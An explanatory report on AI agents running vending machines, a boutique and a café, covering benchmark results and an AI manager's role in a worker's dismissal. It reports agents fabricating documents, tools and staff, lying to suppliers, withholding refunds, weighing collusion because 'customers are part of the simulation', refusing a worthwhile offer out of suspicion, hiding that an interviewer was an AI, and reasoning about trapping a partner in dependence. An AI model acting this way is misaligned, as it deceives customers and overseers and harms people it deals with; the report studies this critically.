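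Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 did none of the lying that earlier Claude models had done, and earned much less. Its honesty may explain part of the difference, since Opus 4.7 talked suppliers down to about half the price that Opus 4.8 accepted, and inventing quotes probably helped. But honesty can't explain why Opus 4.8 sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, or why it often left its machine mostly empty.

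The newest models don't follow a simple trend. Opus 5.5 considered collusion about thirty times and rejected it each time, but it still lied to suppliers and refused refunds. GPT-6 Sol was the first GPT model that Andon Labs caught lying to suppliers, and it also kept goods it had never paid for.

### The instruction to make money

The instructions encourage some of this behavior. They tell the agent that only its bank balance counts, and some versions told it to do whatever it took to increase that balance. Refunds lower the score, and no authority in the game punishes an agent for withholding them. TechRepublic warns that an agent with a hard target and no useful way to escalate a problem may learn that ethical limits don't affect the outcome.

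The models behave very differently even though they all get much the same instructions. Those instructions can explain why an agent looks for ways to save money on refunds, but not why GPT-5.5 paid all of them and Opus 4.7 paid none. That difference must come mostly from how the companies trained the models. Running one model with and without a sentence telling it to obey the law and deal honestly would show how much the wording matters.

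### The suspicion of being in a simulation

The models often recognise that the business is simulated. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) quotes Fable 5 reasoning that it could skip a payment because "customers are part of the simulation anyway". In another run, Fable 5 ruled out price-fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", but later considered a pricing agreement that it could pass off as stabilising the market. Opus 4.8 considered whether another agent might report it for collusion, found no rule against it and went ahead. When it did refuse, the reason seemed to be a penalty in the game. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, had given ethical reasons for refusing.

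On a charitable reading, these models recognise the simulation as a game and behave like a person who bluffs at poker but is honest at work. According to Lubnina, Petersson replies that people usually keep games and real life separate, but nobody has shown that current models do. A model could also mistake real customers for simulated ones, and then its good behaviour in settings it recognises as real wouldn't protect them.

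Tests with real money give some support to Petersson. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) gave each of seven leading models $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its providers blocked it. It then sent strangers invoices totalling $12,431 for work it had never done, which the company cancelled. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from an online forum and spammed them.

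These cases show that AI agents also behave badly in real businesses, but not that they do so as often as in simulations. Some evidence from the real shops suggests that they do so less often. Anthropic's office agent was too generous with refunds, whereas many of the simulated agents paid almost none. But the office agent ran on Sonnet models, including Sonnet 4.5, which also sounded scrupulous in the simulation. The difference may therefore be mostly between older and newer models, not between real and simulated shops. A fair comparison would test the same model in both settings, and Andon Labs has not published one. According to Lubnina, the researchers regard the Arena results as closer to individual observations than to a firm basis for ranking models by trustworthiness.

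### What the simulation leaves out

Vending-Bench 2 tests some of the skills that the real agents lacked and misses others entirely:

| Problem in a real business | Vending-Bench 2 |
|---|---|
| Selling below cost | Tests it, since every bad price lowers the final balance |
| Late deliveries and unreliable suppliers | Tests both |
| Ordering eggs for a café with no stove | Leaves it out, because a vending machine needs no kitchen |
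| A shop with no sign and empty windows | Leaves it out, because a formula decides how many people buy |
| Customers who came once out of curiosity | Leaves them out |
| Clerks who are late or not on the schedule | Leaves them out, because the agent restocks with a software tool |
| Customers who argue for discounts or forge documents | Tests complaints and refund demands, but not a newsroom of determined journalists |

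The simulation also leaves out customers' taste. A formula can lower sales when a price is too high or the choice too narrow, but it can't predict whether people in Cow Hollow want another candle. An agent in the simulation does well by finding popular snacks at a low price, and it can easily look up which snacks are popular. Luna had to guess what strangers would like in a new kind of shop, and the customers who looked around and left didn't tell it what they disliked.

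The largest omission is the cost of the premises. The simulated machine costs $2 a day, while the boutique's rent is about $247 a day. GPT-6 Astra's profit of $14,200 a year, or about $39 a day, would cover less than a sixth of that rent. Even the $63,000 a year that a strong human player might make would not cover it. A shop can sell more than a vending machine because it is bigger, but most shops succeed or fail depending on whether enough customers come in to cover the lease, and Vending-Bench doesn't test this.

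### Scores and real profits

*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a group mostly from the Chinese AI company StepFun, describes a simulator with a firmer basis in reality. The group used six months of sales records from 99 real vending machines, then tested its customer model on eight later weeks of sales at 67 machines. The model predicted the total number of items sold to within 0.7%. It was much less accurate for a single machine in a single week, with errors that added up to 47% of actual sales, but repeating each machine's recent average did worse, at 56%.

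The simulation's designers chose the numbers for how customers react to prices and did not test them. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to predict profit, because price is one of the main things the agent controls.

In AutoVend, one agent runs 20 vending machines for 180 days, starting with 40,000 yuan. Stock expires, and every visit to a machine costs money. Shi and colleagues also tested a simple program with no language model, which restocks each week and balances lost sales against waste. The program finished with 211,000 yuan in cash and stock. GPT-6.1 Sol finished with 309,000, but the other four models ended with between 92,000 and 148,000, less than the program, which also has no token costs.

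Simulations can reproduce the stock-keeping mistakes of real shops. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted less stock than any other model, but its machines were empty a quarter of the time, and it made less than half as much as the program. The café's agent also gave up sales to reduce waste when it stopped buying fresh food. Kimi K3 ordered an identical bundle of 21 products six times in about a month, even though it already had 2,158 units of one of them in the warehouse. This was similar to the candle problem, but on a larger scale. A model that makes these mistakes in AutoVend should probably not run a café.

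Nobody seems to have published a study comparing a model's simulated score with the profit the same model makes in a real business. Andon Labs was in a good position to do so, because its office machines ran on several models, but its safety report gave a single sales total for all of them.

The model changes at the two shops don't show whether simulated results predict real ones. GPT-5.5, which took over the café, scores a respectable $7,524 on Vending-Bench 2, but sales fell at both shops as the novelty wore off, so the new models may have helped sales, hurt them or made no difference.

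Simulated scores don't look very useful for predicting how models do with real online businesses either. Grok 4.5 averages $3,887 in the simulated year, but it earned nothing in the three-day Bottleneck Labs test, and neither did the other six models. Andon Labs has also let models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google start 15 online businesses. When the company's page listed their results, all 15 were losing money, and together they had made 12 sales. Businesses started by Anthropic's models made 11 of those sales and OpenAI's made none, although OpenAI's models hold the top places on Vending-Bench 2. Twelve sales are too few to rank the models, but they suggest that finding a first customer is a separate skill, which running a simulated machine on a busy street doesn't require.

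The scores are probably most informative about the office vending machines. Much like the simulated machine, these have regular customers nearby, no shop lease and no clerks. They also went from losses to reported profits over roughly the same period that the simulated scores rose.

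## Why do the agents make these mistakes?

The agents' mistakes have several causes, so no single fix would prevent them all. Training to be helpful best explains why agents gave goods away and made up answers. Their mistakes with stock and schedules have more to do with lost information, weak judgement and a poor sense of the physical world.

| Failure | Example | Most likely cause |
|---|---|---|
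| Giving in to customers | Selling a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 | Training to be helpful |
| Making things up | Describing a safety inspection that never took place | Training to be helpful |
| Escalating language | Declaring a "nuclear" crisis over unpaid refunds | Reading their own and each other's messages for hours |
| Losing information | Closing the boutique at weekends although staff were on the schedule | Software and model together |
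| Missing physical common sense | Ordering eggs for a café with no stove | Limits of the model, and missing facts about the premises |
| Weak business judgement | Defending the café's hours because nothing sold while it was closed | Limits of the model |

The most detailed evidence is still Andon Labs' August 2025 safety report on its office vending machines, but the models have improved a lot since then. The company picked out eight striking examples and did not count each kind of failure, so the report is a better guide to what can go wrong than to how often it does.

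### Eagerness to please

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to please the person it is talking to at the expense of its task or the truth. All of Andon Labs' agents showed it in 2025. They gave discounts despite explicit instructions not to, and their price estimates were too optimistic. One agent created a board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman.

The most expensive case began when an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4 held a happy hour to raise sales, cutting the price of everything to $1, including special orders. A customer who saw nothing he wanted in stock asked if he could buy credit and use it later. The agent offered him $50 of credit for $1.

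Another customer then asked for a thousand of these credits, for $1,000. At first the agent took this to mean $1,000 of credit, which would have been an even exchange. The customer corrected it, and the agent agreed to give him $50,000 of credit. It then let him pay the $1,000 out of his new credit, so he got almost $49,000 of credit for nothing. That was more than three times the total sales of all seven machines, which were a little over $14,000.

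The happy-hour orders were the more immediate problem, because credit costs a shop nothing until a customer spends it. When a customer asked for a Tesla Cybertruck, an electric pickup truck, the agent added it to his order for $1. By the agent's count, the orders would cost $493,345 to fill and bring in $40. After someone it called a trusted adviser questioned whether the shop could afford the offer, the agent reported this to Andon Labs and asked for guidance. Its message also listed the $1,000 for the credits as a major injection of cash, although it had let the customer pay in credit. It eventually cancelled the orders.

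Eagerness to please explains why the agent kept saying yes, but it doesn't explain the whole case, because the agent itself had named the rate of 50 to 1. A customer had also got it to include scores for "trust" and "business" in every message, and Andon Labs thought it gave these scores far more weight than profit. The customer who received the $50,000 got 10 out of 10 for both.

The agent could add up the costs, as its later message showed, but it didn't until somebody raised the question. Luna made a similar mistake with bottled water and cancelled the order once an employee asked it to think. Andon Labs found that reminding an agent of its profit goal generally helped, whether the reminder came from staff or a well-meaning customer.

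### Invented tools, colleagues and documents

Fabrication means stating invented facts, documents, people or tools as real, with or without intent to deceive. Backlund asked an agent running on GPT-5 how it was dealing with Amazon. The agent said it had a script that logged in, filled the shopping cart and left the last button for a human to click. It had no such tool. When Backlund asked for details, the agent invented the script's name, inputs and outputs.

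Backlund accused the agent of lying and warned that the company might replace its model or shut it down. The agent offered to stop filling carts in advance and send product links instead, but it never admitted that it had not been filling any carts.

Another agent ran on a small OpenAI model called gpt-oss-20b. When Petersson asked it who made sure that its prices were fair, it described a pricing and finance team of four people. When he asked for their names, it reasoned that it had none and should not fabricate real ones. It then chose "generic" names, such as Alex Martinez, and presented them as the team's.

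The same model also invented a safety inspection when Petersson asked for the latest monthly report, which did not exist. In its reasoning, the agent noted that it had no file and could not send email, and it considered saying that it was still looking. Instead it gave him a made-up link and a summary that reported no fire hazards, and said it had emailed him the full document. This is probably the most worrying of the three cases, because a manager who believed the summary might not arrange a real inspection.

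It is hard to tell from an agent's messages whether it is lying or mistaken. If an agent tells a customer that a parcel has shipped when it hasn't, it may have lost track of the parcel's status, failed to check it, or known it and said something else. Andon Labs judged most false statements about orders to be unintentional, and the agents usually apologised when customers pointed them out.

An agent's written reasoning can help separate these cases. The agent that invented the inspection had written that it lacked the document, so forgetfulness can't explain its answer. The GPT-5 case is less clear, because Andon Labs published the conversation without the model's reasoning. The model may have produced a plausible account of how such an agent would normally place orders, then made its later answers fit the first one. Even when the reasoning is available, a model can leave things out of it.

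In nearly all the deception that Andon Labs found in 2025, agents invented something to please a customer. This suggests that fabrication was largely another result of sycophancy, since an honest answer would have disappointed the customer.

### Agents that alarm each other

One evening, customers were waiting for refunds that Andon Labs' staff had to pay by hand, and nobody from the company had replied for at least half an hour. The CEO agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, filled its reasoning with capital letters, skulls and explosions and declared an "EMPIRE NUCLEAR PAYMENT APOCALYPSE". It also wrote many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same style. Telling the customers their refunds would be late would have been more useful.

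Andon Labs calls this escalation, and it can be cheerful as well as panicked. When a customer suggested stocking gym membership cards, the operations agent promised more than $500 a month at "zero risk" before doing any research. The CEO agent replied that this would transform the empire.

The agents' language grows more extreme because a model tends to continue in the style of the text it has just read, so one excited message makes the next more likely. Messages to customers stayed more professional, perhaps because customers kept bringing the conversation back to ordinary matters. In extreme cases, the apparent urgency led agents to use their tools inefficiently.

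### Lost information and missing common sense

An agent can lose track of information, make a mistake as a result, and then invent an explanation for it. Soon after the boutique opened, Luna lost track of its scheduling tool and began planning shifts in its own text files, which became a mess. It then closed the shop at weekends, saying that this gave the team a break and let it focus on operations. Backlund told Latent Space that Luna had used the tool to schedule people for those weekends.

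Agents also struggle with physical common sense. The best-known examples are odd purchases, Mona's eggs and Luna's candles, but *IEEE Spectrum*, as quoted by Slashdot, reported a clearer one. Luna repeatedly mistook a built-in electrical cover in photos of the shop floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk to remove it. A human manager might make this mistake once, but would remember the answer or walk over and look.

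Andon Labs has also tested models' spatial understanding with Blueprint-Bench, in which a model has to draw an apartment's floor plan from 20 interior photographs. When the founders spoke to Latent Space, no model had done statistically better than chance. This may help explain the mistake with the coaster, but it has little to do with Mona's mistake with the eggs, since recognizing that the kitchen had no stove didn't require understanding its layout.

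### What the agents did not do

In 2025, Andon Labs saw no agent refuse maintenance, resist being shut down or try to collect sensitive information from customers. The agents tried to enter new markets and win more customers, but the company considered this normal for a growing business. The CEO agent talked about its "empire" but did not act on this talk. When Backlund threatened to shut down the GPT-5 agent, it changed its workflow and continued with an order for an Apple Watch.

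This is only partly reassuring, because a vending agent in 2025 had few ways to resist, and these observations came from ordinary operation rather than an experiment that gave an agent a strong reason to try. Later simulations also produced something closer to power-seeking. In his mid-2026 talk, Petersson quoted Claude Fable reasoning that it could profit by controlling another operator's supply chain and "locking him into a dependent relationship". Petersson wasn't sure whether this would be illegal, and some human businesses do the same, but it goes further than looking for new customers.

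### Is the training to blame?

Anthropic suspects that many of the problems in its office shop came from training the models to be helpful, which led them to make business decisions like a friend who wants to be nice. AI companies train models to respond usefully to requests, and a request for a discount looks much like any other. The same training could explain the invented inspection, since providing a document looks more helpful than apologizing.

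Instructions can partly offset the effects of training, but not reliably. Firmer instructions eventually reduced Claudius's unwise discounts, yet the profit-minded CEO agent still granted most requests.

A cleaner test would compare two versions of one model that differed only in their training. Nobody has published one for these businesses, but comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.7 comes fairly close. Opus 4.8 earned less in simulation, which surprised Andon Labs so much that the team first suspected a problem with its own benchmark. According to Petersson, Anthropic wrote in the model's system card, which describes its development and testing, that it had removed some training in business skills. If he is right, this could explain why Opus 4.8 lost so much money to fraudulent wholesalers. But the two models may also have differed in other ways.

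While the café ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, a customer asked for a 99% discount and the agent agreed, which was part of the reason Andon Labs replaced the model. GPT-5.5 was much harder to manipulate, but it also turned down an influencer who offered to promote the café to 17,000 followers in return for something free. Petersson thought the offer was worth accepting, and it probably was, since a coffee costs a café little and this one badly needed customers. He guesses that OpenAI's training against manipulation made the model too suspicious.

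These incidents suggest that a company can train a language model to reduce its tendency to please, but the agent still has to judge which requests are good for the business.

### Is the software to blame?

Claudius did better once it had better records and had to check costs before quoting prices, though the AI models running it also changed. Better software is most likely to help when the agent is missing a fact, such as what an item cost or whether a parcel has arrived.

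Giving an agent information helps less when it ignores what it already has. Luna had a working scheduling tool and stopped using it. The software gave the GPT-5 agent a list of its tools, but the agent still described one that wasn't on it. Stricter software could have prevented some of the damage by making Luna enter all shifts in one place, or by refusing any sale below cost. Refusing such sales would have kept the Cybertruck off the order, whatever the agent decided.

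The wording of the instructions also matters, at least in simulations. The founders told Latent Space that they had tried different wordings on some models. When they told a model that its score depended only on how ethical it was, misconduct such as lying and price-fixing stopped. With milder wording, it sometimes happened. When they told a model that it was in a simulation and that its actions affected nobody, it behaved worse. They gave no figures, so the size of these effects is unclear. The tests also concerned ruthless behaviour, so the results may not apply to an agent that is too generous.

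### Is the setting to blame?

The office agents served people at AI companies, who enjoy trying to fool a model. In 2025 there were usually several attempts a day at each site. Outsiders also deceived the agents, by exploiting gaps in the software and the agents' readiness to believe people. Andon Labs welcomed this as free safety testing but acknowledged that it made the trials less realistic. Customers in an ordinary office would probably have tried fewer tricks such as ordering pickup trucks for $1.

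The customers explain a good part of the giveaways. Anthropic's shop improved partly because the company's staff tired of asking for deals, while a similar system collapsed with different customers at the Wall Street Journal. Customers explain much less of what went wrong at the boutique and the café, where the agents bought candles and eggs without being tricked. The refund crisis didn't require a hostile customer either, since it grew out of a slow reply.

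A reporter for SFGate, whom Slashdot quoted in September, had a different objection to the setting, which was that the boutique was too badly designed as an experiment to yield proper results. This is a fair objection to using the boutique to compare models or measure how often they fail. But the boutique can still help identify which kinds of failure occur, because one well-documented incident is enough to show that a failure can happen.

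### What happens when only the model changes?

Andon Labs has begun using a method that partly addresses the objection. It copies an agent's real history up to a chosen moment, then continues from there in simulation, repeatedly and with different models. Because the history is real, the agents are less likely to notice the change. In a demonstration, Petersson asked a copy of the boutique's agent whether it was in a simulation, and it replied that it was running a very real store.

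The company used the method to study a mistake at one of its online radio stations, where models choose what to broadcast. A listener had asked Gemini's station for a song strongly associated with Nazi marches, and the agent had played it. Andon Labs then repeated the request 25 times with each of four models:

| Model | How often it played the song |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | Over 90% of trials |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | About half |
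| Claude Opus 4.8 | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | Never |

All four models got the same request in a copy of the same station, so most of the difference must come from the models. The models that never played the song might still play it occasionally, since a model that played it 10% of the time would have about a 7% chance of refusing 25 times in a row.

The experiment can't show whether the better models were more capable or had just been trained differently. But agents sometimes made mistakes even when they had the knowledge to avoid them. In some trials, Gemini noted that the song had historical baggage and that Gemini needed to be very careful, then played it anyway. The agent that invented the safety inspection had also written down the relevant facts before ignoring them.

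Other mistakes look more like limits of ability. When Andon Labs asked GPT-5.5 to justify the café's opening hours, it found that nobody had ever bought anything earlier or later in the day and took this as proof that the schedule was right. But the café had never opened earlier or later, so nobody could have. To learn whether people would buy coffee at eight in the morning, the agent would have had to open at eight for a week or two and compare the extra sales with the extra wages.

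The radio agents also had trouble planning ahead. One sold an advertising slot for $250, but the stations tended to spend money as soon as it came in, often on new songs. Backlund said similarly in *When an AI agent opens a new store* that Luna could do each of a shopkeeper's tasks individually but might lack "a strategic element". Luna could order stock, set prices and hire people, yet it doesn't seem to have recognised that the boutique could not cover its rent.

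### What has improved since 2025?

Breakdowns are the problem that has declined the most. In an early test, Andon Labs put Claude Sonnet 3.5 in charge of a small robot whose charger wasn't working. As the battery ran down, the model wrote pages about its existential crisis, including a musical about its failure to dock. The company's founders told Latent Space that later models did this much less in a repeat of the test. Newer models also complete the full simulated year of Vending-Bench 2, whereas early ones often gave up or went bankrupt.

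In the Latent Space interview, the founders blamed those early collapses on overfull context windows, which AI companies had not yet trained their models to handle. Their own 2025 paper doesn't really support this explanation. Newer models may cope better with long tasks in general, not just with long texts.

Pricing has improved too. Claudius is less likely to quote too low a price, and Luna usually holds firm when customers haggle. But the café's 99% discount dates from 2026, so at least one leading model still had this weakness then. Memory and physical common sense have improved less clearly, as Luna's text files and the supposed coaster show.

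The 2026 incidents also come from harder jobs. Petersson said that the vending machines barely worked at first, worked reasonably well about six months later and then became too easy, so the company moved on to a café. Continued reports of mistakes therefore don't mean that the agents have stopped improving.

The agents' motives for deception have changed more than the amount of it has declined. In 2025, the agents mostly made things up to please customers, at the shop's expense. In the 2026 simulations, several models lied to suppliers or withheld refunds to make more money. In the Latent Space interview, Petersson said that the Claude models' lying was growing with each new model, and that such faults worried him more than those that were shrinking. At the time, OpenAI's newer models were lying less, but GPT-6 Sol later broke that pattern.

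## What happens to people who work for an AI manager?

The agents are eager to please their staff too. Workers at the San Francisco boutique say their AI manager, Luna, excuses almost anything and forgets a lot. One worker lost their job in 2026 after Luna recommended dismissal, but Andon Labs had steered it towards that recommendation. Andon Labs is also the legal employer, so the workers' rights don't depend on how Luna treats them.

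### Getting hired

Luna advertised for a "Store Operations Associate" on the job site Indeed and set the pay itself. NBC News' *AI is the boss at this retail store. What could go wrong?* reports that more than 100 people applied, by Luna's count, and that Luna interviewed about 20 of them over Google Meet with its camera off. The calls lasted 5 to 15 minutes, according to News Anyway. Luna immediately rejected computer science and physics students because they had no retail experience.

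Luna chose not to tell applicants that it was an AI unless they asked. When someone at Andon Labs asked why, it replied that mentioning this in the listing would confuse people and "likely deter good applicants". That is a poor reason, because it implies that applicants would care. When one applicant remarked on the missing video, Luna answered honestly: "I have no face!" Applicants who didn't ask may have finished the interview without knowing they had spoken to an AI.

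The applicants were probably also talking to the weaker of Luna's two models. Claude wrote the messages, but Luna's voice ran on a small, fast version of Gemini that got confused more easily. NBC News doesn't specify which model conducted the interviews, but they were spoken.

Felix Johnson, whom Luna hired, had been wary of the listing because Indeed carries many AI scams. He told NBC News that he left the interview impressed and "a little jarred". The contractor who painted the shop's mural was much less happy. The painter had not realised at first that the customer was an AI, and said the whole experience felt "a bit like a scam". They finished the job, but asked NBC News for anonymity because they feared Luna might retaliate.

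Luna was hasty in choosing a replacement for the worker dismissed for lateness. Barmann reports that it recommended a candidate who had missed the first interview and was possibly underqualified.

Mona did much the same work at the café. Fortune (2026) reports that Mona posted the job listings, screened résumés, interviewed people by phone and made the offers by itself.

### Pay

Luna paid its staff $22 to $24 an hour, when San Francisco's minimum wage was $19.18. Success magazine reports that Luna paid women $2 an hour less than the man it hired. For someone working 30 hours a week, that difference comes to about $3,100 a year.

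NBC News gives Johnson's title as store lead, so if he was the better-paid worker, the pay gap may reflect extra responsibility. Three employees are also too few to show a pattern. But California's equal pay law doesn't require proof that anyone meant to discriminate. If the jobs are substantially similar, Andon Labs, as the employer, would have to justify the difference, for example by seniority, whatever Luna's reasons were.

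At first, the only benefit Luna offered was a discount on the shop's merchandise. American law doesn't require such a small employer to provide health insurance, and a human owner with the same budget might have offered the same benefits.

### Daily work

The staff do what Luna can't, such as watering plants, unpacking stock, greeting customers and looking out for shoplifters. Luna gives them instructions over Slack and watches the shop through still images from a security camera. During one quiet hour, it saw an employee using a phone and tightened the staff handbook's rules on phones. Petersson told NBC News that this felt "dystopian".

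Luna monitors its workers but has not been strict with them. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which summarises a New York Times report, says that Luna approved every request for time off, even when this left nobody to open the shop, and excused all 27 late arrivals. When a worker who had forgotten her credit card asked for a small advance on her wages, Luna offered to send it by Venmo, although it had no Venmo account.

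Most of this was generous to the staff at the shop's expense, but Luna also posted one employee's salary in a public Slack channel and often messaged people late at night and at weekends. A human manager would probably know from their own time off that such messages were intrusive, but Luna has no such experience. An employer in California must also pay hourly staff for the time they spend answering. Software that held routine messages until the next shift would solve most of the problem with out-of-hours messages.

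Andon Labs' researchers also evaluate the Slack messages, so the workers are subjects in an experiment too. This makes serious mistreatment easier to catch, but it gives workers less privacy when they write to their manager.

The café's baristas have also had problems with time off, since Mona forgot holiday requests and one of its emergency orders brought a barista in on his day off. Petersson says the café has passed a labour inspection, which is some reassurance, although he heads the company that employs the baristas. Swedish inspectors can examine workload and working hours as well as equipment, so how much the pass shows about Mona as a manager depends on what they checked.

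### The dismissal

Andon Labs announced the dismissal on 14 August 2026. It probably happened some weeks earlier, because News Anyway places it before another case of lateness in July. NDTV's *For The First Time, AI Boss Fires Human Employee At US Store* reproduces the announcement, in which the company said Luna was running on Claude Opus 4.8 at the time.

Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* gives the fullest account. Luna wrote an attendance policy after being asked whether the shop had basic workplace rules. Under it, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days could lead to a formal written warning, and further lateness could lead to shorter hours or dismissal.

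One employee was late for 17 of 23 shifts. On a Sunday when they were working alone, they opened the shop 68 minutes late. At that rate, they would have been late three times by about their fourth shift, but Luna, the AI manager, gave no warning. When the employee wrote that they would be in at 10:45, Luna told them not to rush because the shop was always quiet at that hour, and they clocked in at 11:08.

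Andon Labs says the handbook had disappeared from Luna's memory, which explains why Luna didn't apply the policy. Remembering it might not have been enough, though. The policy counted only unexcused late arrivals, and Luna excused every one, so the count might not have reached three all summer even with the handbook in memory.

Andon Labs eventually asked Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, which was milder than the written warning in its own policy. It argued against dismissal because no earlier formal disciplinary step was on file.

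An Andon Labs employee then told Luna that formal conversations with the worker had already taken place in person. According to Lubnina, the same employee wrote that something seemed to go wrong on every shift the worker had, and asked Luna to consider whether the shop was really the right place for the worker. Petersson has admitted that this was a leading question. Luna reviewed the record again and recommended parting ways.

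Staff at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. According to Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI* (2026), Luna recommended giving the news in a conversation, which a person had to hold.

Another incident seems to have happened after the decision but before the worker left. The worker messaged that they were going out to a store, and Luna told them to stop because nobody else was there to look after the shop. The door camera then showed the shop open and empty. Luna wrote to Andon Labs that this reinforced "the separation already greenlit", so the incident can't have caused the decision.

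Reports disagree about whether the worker had fair warning. Stan writes that Luna gave progressive warnings and arranged extra training for months. Mint reports that Luna gave no warnings, and quotes Luna's message about the lack of a formal step. Mint's version is more convincing. Stan may have meant the conversations that Andon Labs says took place in person. If people held those conversations, they took over the hardest part of Luna's job.

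Luna kept telling the worker in writing that lateness was no problem, while the company behind Luna was apparently telling them the opposite. A written warning after the third late arrival might have been kinder, because it would have given the worker a clear chance to improve.

### Did an AI fire anyone?

Andon Labs describes this as the first time, to its knowledge, that an AI boss has fired a human. But the company's own staff took several of the most important steps:

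| Step | Who took it |
|---|---|
| Writing the attendance policy | Luna, after a question about workplace rules |
| Raising the lateness as a problem | Andon Labs |
| Finding the policy again | Luna, at Andon Labs' request |
| Speaking to the worker in person | People, according to what Andon Labs told Luna |
| Recommending dismissal | Luna, after a leading question |
| Approving the dismissal and carrying it out | Andon Labs |

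It is more accurate to say that Luna recommended a dismissal its overseers were already considering than to say that it fired the worker. A manager who fires someone normally starts the process, whereas Luna had to be asked twice, and Barmann thought people had led it to the decision. Human review alone doesn't make the company's description wrong, because in many companies a manager recommends a dismissal, the personnel department carries it out, and people still say the manager fired the worker.

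Luna's opinion may still have mattered. The Star's *A real-life Terminator* (2026) quotes a statement in which Andon Labs said it had not been sure that current models would make this decision. Petersson told Business Insider that the company would step in if Luna did something illegal or unethical, and that it saw no need to here. But when Luna first suggested a warning, the company replied with both a new fact and a strong hint, so we can't tell which of them changed Luna's answer. Andon Labs could find out by replaying the conversation with the fact but without the hint.

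The company replayed the case with seven top models. The most capable ones agreed with Luna, and weaker ones hesitated more. This result is not very surprising if they all got the same leading question, since the worker had been late for about three-quarters of their shifts. The replay doesn't show that any of the models would have raised the problem unprompted. A borderline case, such as a good worker who was late because of a sick child, would reveal more about the models' judgement.

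Luna remained passive even with a newer model. It was running on Claude Fable 5 on the July morning of the 91-minute delay, and had told the employee "no stress, get here safe".

The claim to be first also needs qualifying because, as Lubnina points out, automated systems had already dismissed people, especially temporary workers supervised by algorithms. This case was new in having a language model as manager, with a handbook and conversations to weigh.

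### What the workers say

Kaia Rivera, who opens the boutique in the mornings, called Luna "probably the most lenient boss I have ever had". She also said she has to "boss the boss" because Luna forgets things, and that an AI manager without any humans wouldn't work. A clerk told *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if he ran the store himself, though he considered Luna a decent manager.

These two accounts are consistent. When an AI manager forgets what needs doing, its staff have to remember it. This gives them freedom but also part of the manager's work, which the boutique's staff do for a clerk's wages.

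Another employee told Pirate Wires that it was the easiest job he had ever had, and described Luna as "a damn near non-entity". The dismissal didn't trouble him, since he had found his former colleague unreliable and strange to work with. He worried more that Luna wasn't making money. This is sensible, because a shop that never covers its costs threatens his job more than a manager that excuses everything does.

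The harshest account comes from a worker Lubnina identifies as Felix Carson. He found working for an AI disgusting and said he was there only because he needed a job. He agreed, though, that Luna was lenient and that a human boss would probably have fired his colleague sooner. Ynet's *AI agent put in charge of human workers* attributes similar words to "workers" in the plural, but they seem to come from one person. He may be the Felix Johnson who told NBC News in April that having an AI watch him was "not that bad, at least not yet". If so, he had become much more negative since that interview.

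All these people were still on Andon Labs' payroll when they spoke, which may have made some of them more careful about what they said. The dismissed worker has not been named and did not respond to a request for comment that Lubnina mentions. That worker's account would best show whether the in-person warnings were clear.

This leniency may not last. Petersson warned in The Star that AI companies increasingly train models to be "more ruthless" in pursuing goals, and that people may not want to live in a future where such models can fire them. The simulated vending businesses give his concern some support, since several newer models withheld refunds to protect their balance. A model that treated wages the same way would be a much less lenient boss than Luna.

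### What the law requires

Andon Labs told NBC News that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The workers have guaranteed pay, but they can still lose their jobs. Employment in California is normally "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone for almost any reason except those the law forbids, such as race or retaliation. Andon Labs could have dismissed a worker who was late for 17 shifts even if it had no handbook, gave no warning and didn't use an AI. Workers benefit from having Andon Labs as their employer mainly because they can sue the company if they have a complaint.

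California's civil rights rules have explicitly covered automated decisions in employment since October 2025. An employer is liable if its software discriminates, and it must keep the relevant records for four years. Software can discriminate without considering race or age directly. *From Hire to Fire*, an article in the University of Miami's business law review, describes the case of a man over forty who applied for more than a hundred jobs through systems made by the software company Workday and was rejected every time. The court let his claim proceed under disparate impact, the theory that a rule that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group more than others. Luna's rejection of students would not be enough for such a case, because students are not a protected group.

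A second set of Californian rules, from the state's privacy agency, governs the use of automated technology to make significant decisions, including hiring and dismissal. From January 2027, businesses that use it this way must tell the people affected and give them certain rights to object or get an explanation. These duties don't apply if a person understands the system's output, considers it along with other information and has the authority to change the decision. The review at Andon Labs might well meet this standard. The company is also probably too small for the rules to apply, since they mainly cover businesses with revenue above roughly $26 million or large stores of personal data.

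California lawmakers have tried to go further with the "No Robo Bosses" Act, a union-backed bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone (Morse, 2025). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2025. In June 2026, Marr reported in *Punching In* that the state Senate had passed a revived version, SB 947 (Marr, 2026). A California law passed in 2026 would normally take effect in January 2027, so the bill could not have protected the boutique's worker even if it became law.

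Such a law might have changed little in this case, because people reviewed Luna's recommendation. It would matter more at a company that let its agent dismiss staff without human review. Its effect would also depend on how carefully people reviewed the agent's decisions. MIT IDE's *Adding AI to the Org Chart* describes an experiment in which treating AI agents as fellow employees shifted accountability away from people and made their reviews worse. In a related survey of 1,261 personnel and finance managers, 31% said they already thought of AI as a teammate or employee.

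The café's baristas have stronger protection. Swedish law requires an objective reason for dismissal after any probation period. The EU's data protection law also gives people a general right not to be subject to purely automated decisions that seriously affect them, which would normally include losing a job.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for employers who use software like Mona. It classes AI systems for recruiting, monitoring or dismissing workers as high-risk. Employers must put a competent person in charge of overseeing these systems and tell staff before using them. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025. The European Parliament and the member states both backed moving the start to 2 December 2027, so the duties probably don't bind the café yet.

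The Act's separate disclosure rule was not delayed and has applied since August 2026. It requires companies that supply AI systems to make sure people know when they are dealing with one, unless it is obvious. Mona had hired its baristas before then. If an agent now interviewed applicants in Stockholm as Luna did in San Francisco, with the camera off and without saying it was an AI unless asked, its supplier would probably be breaking the law.

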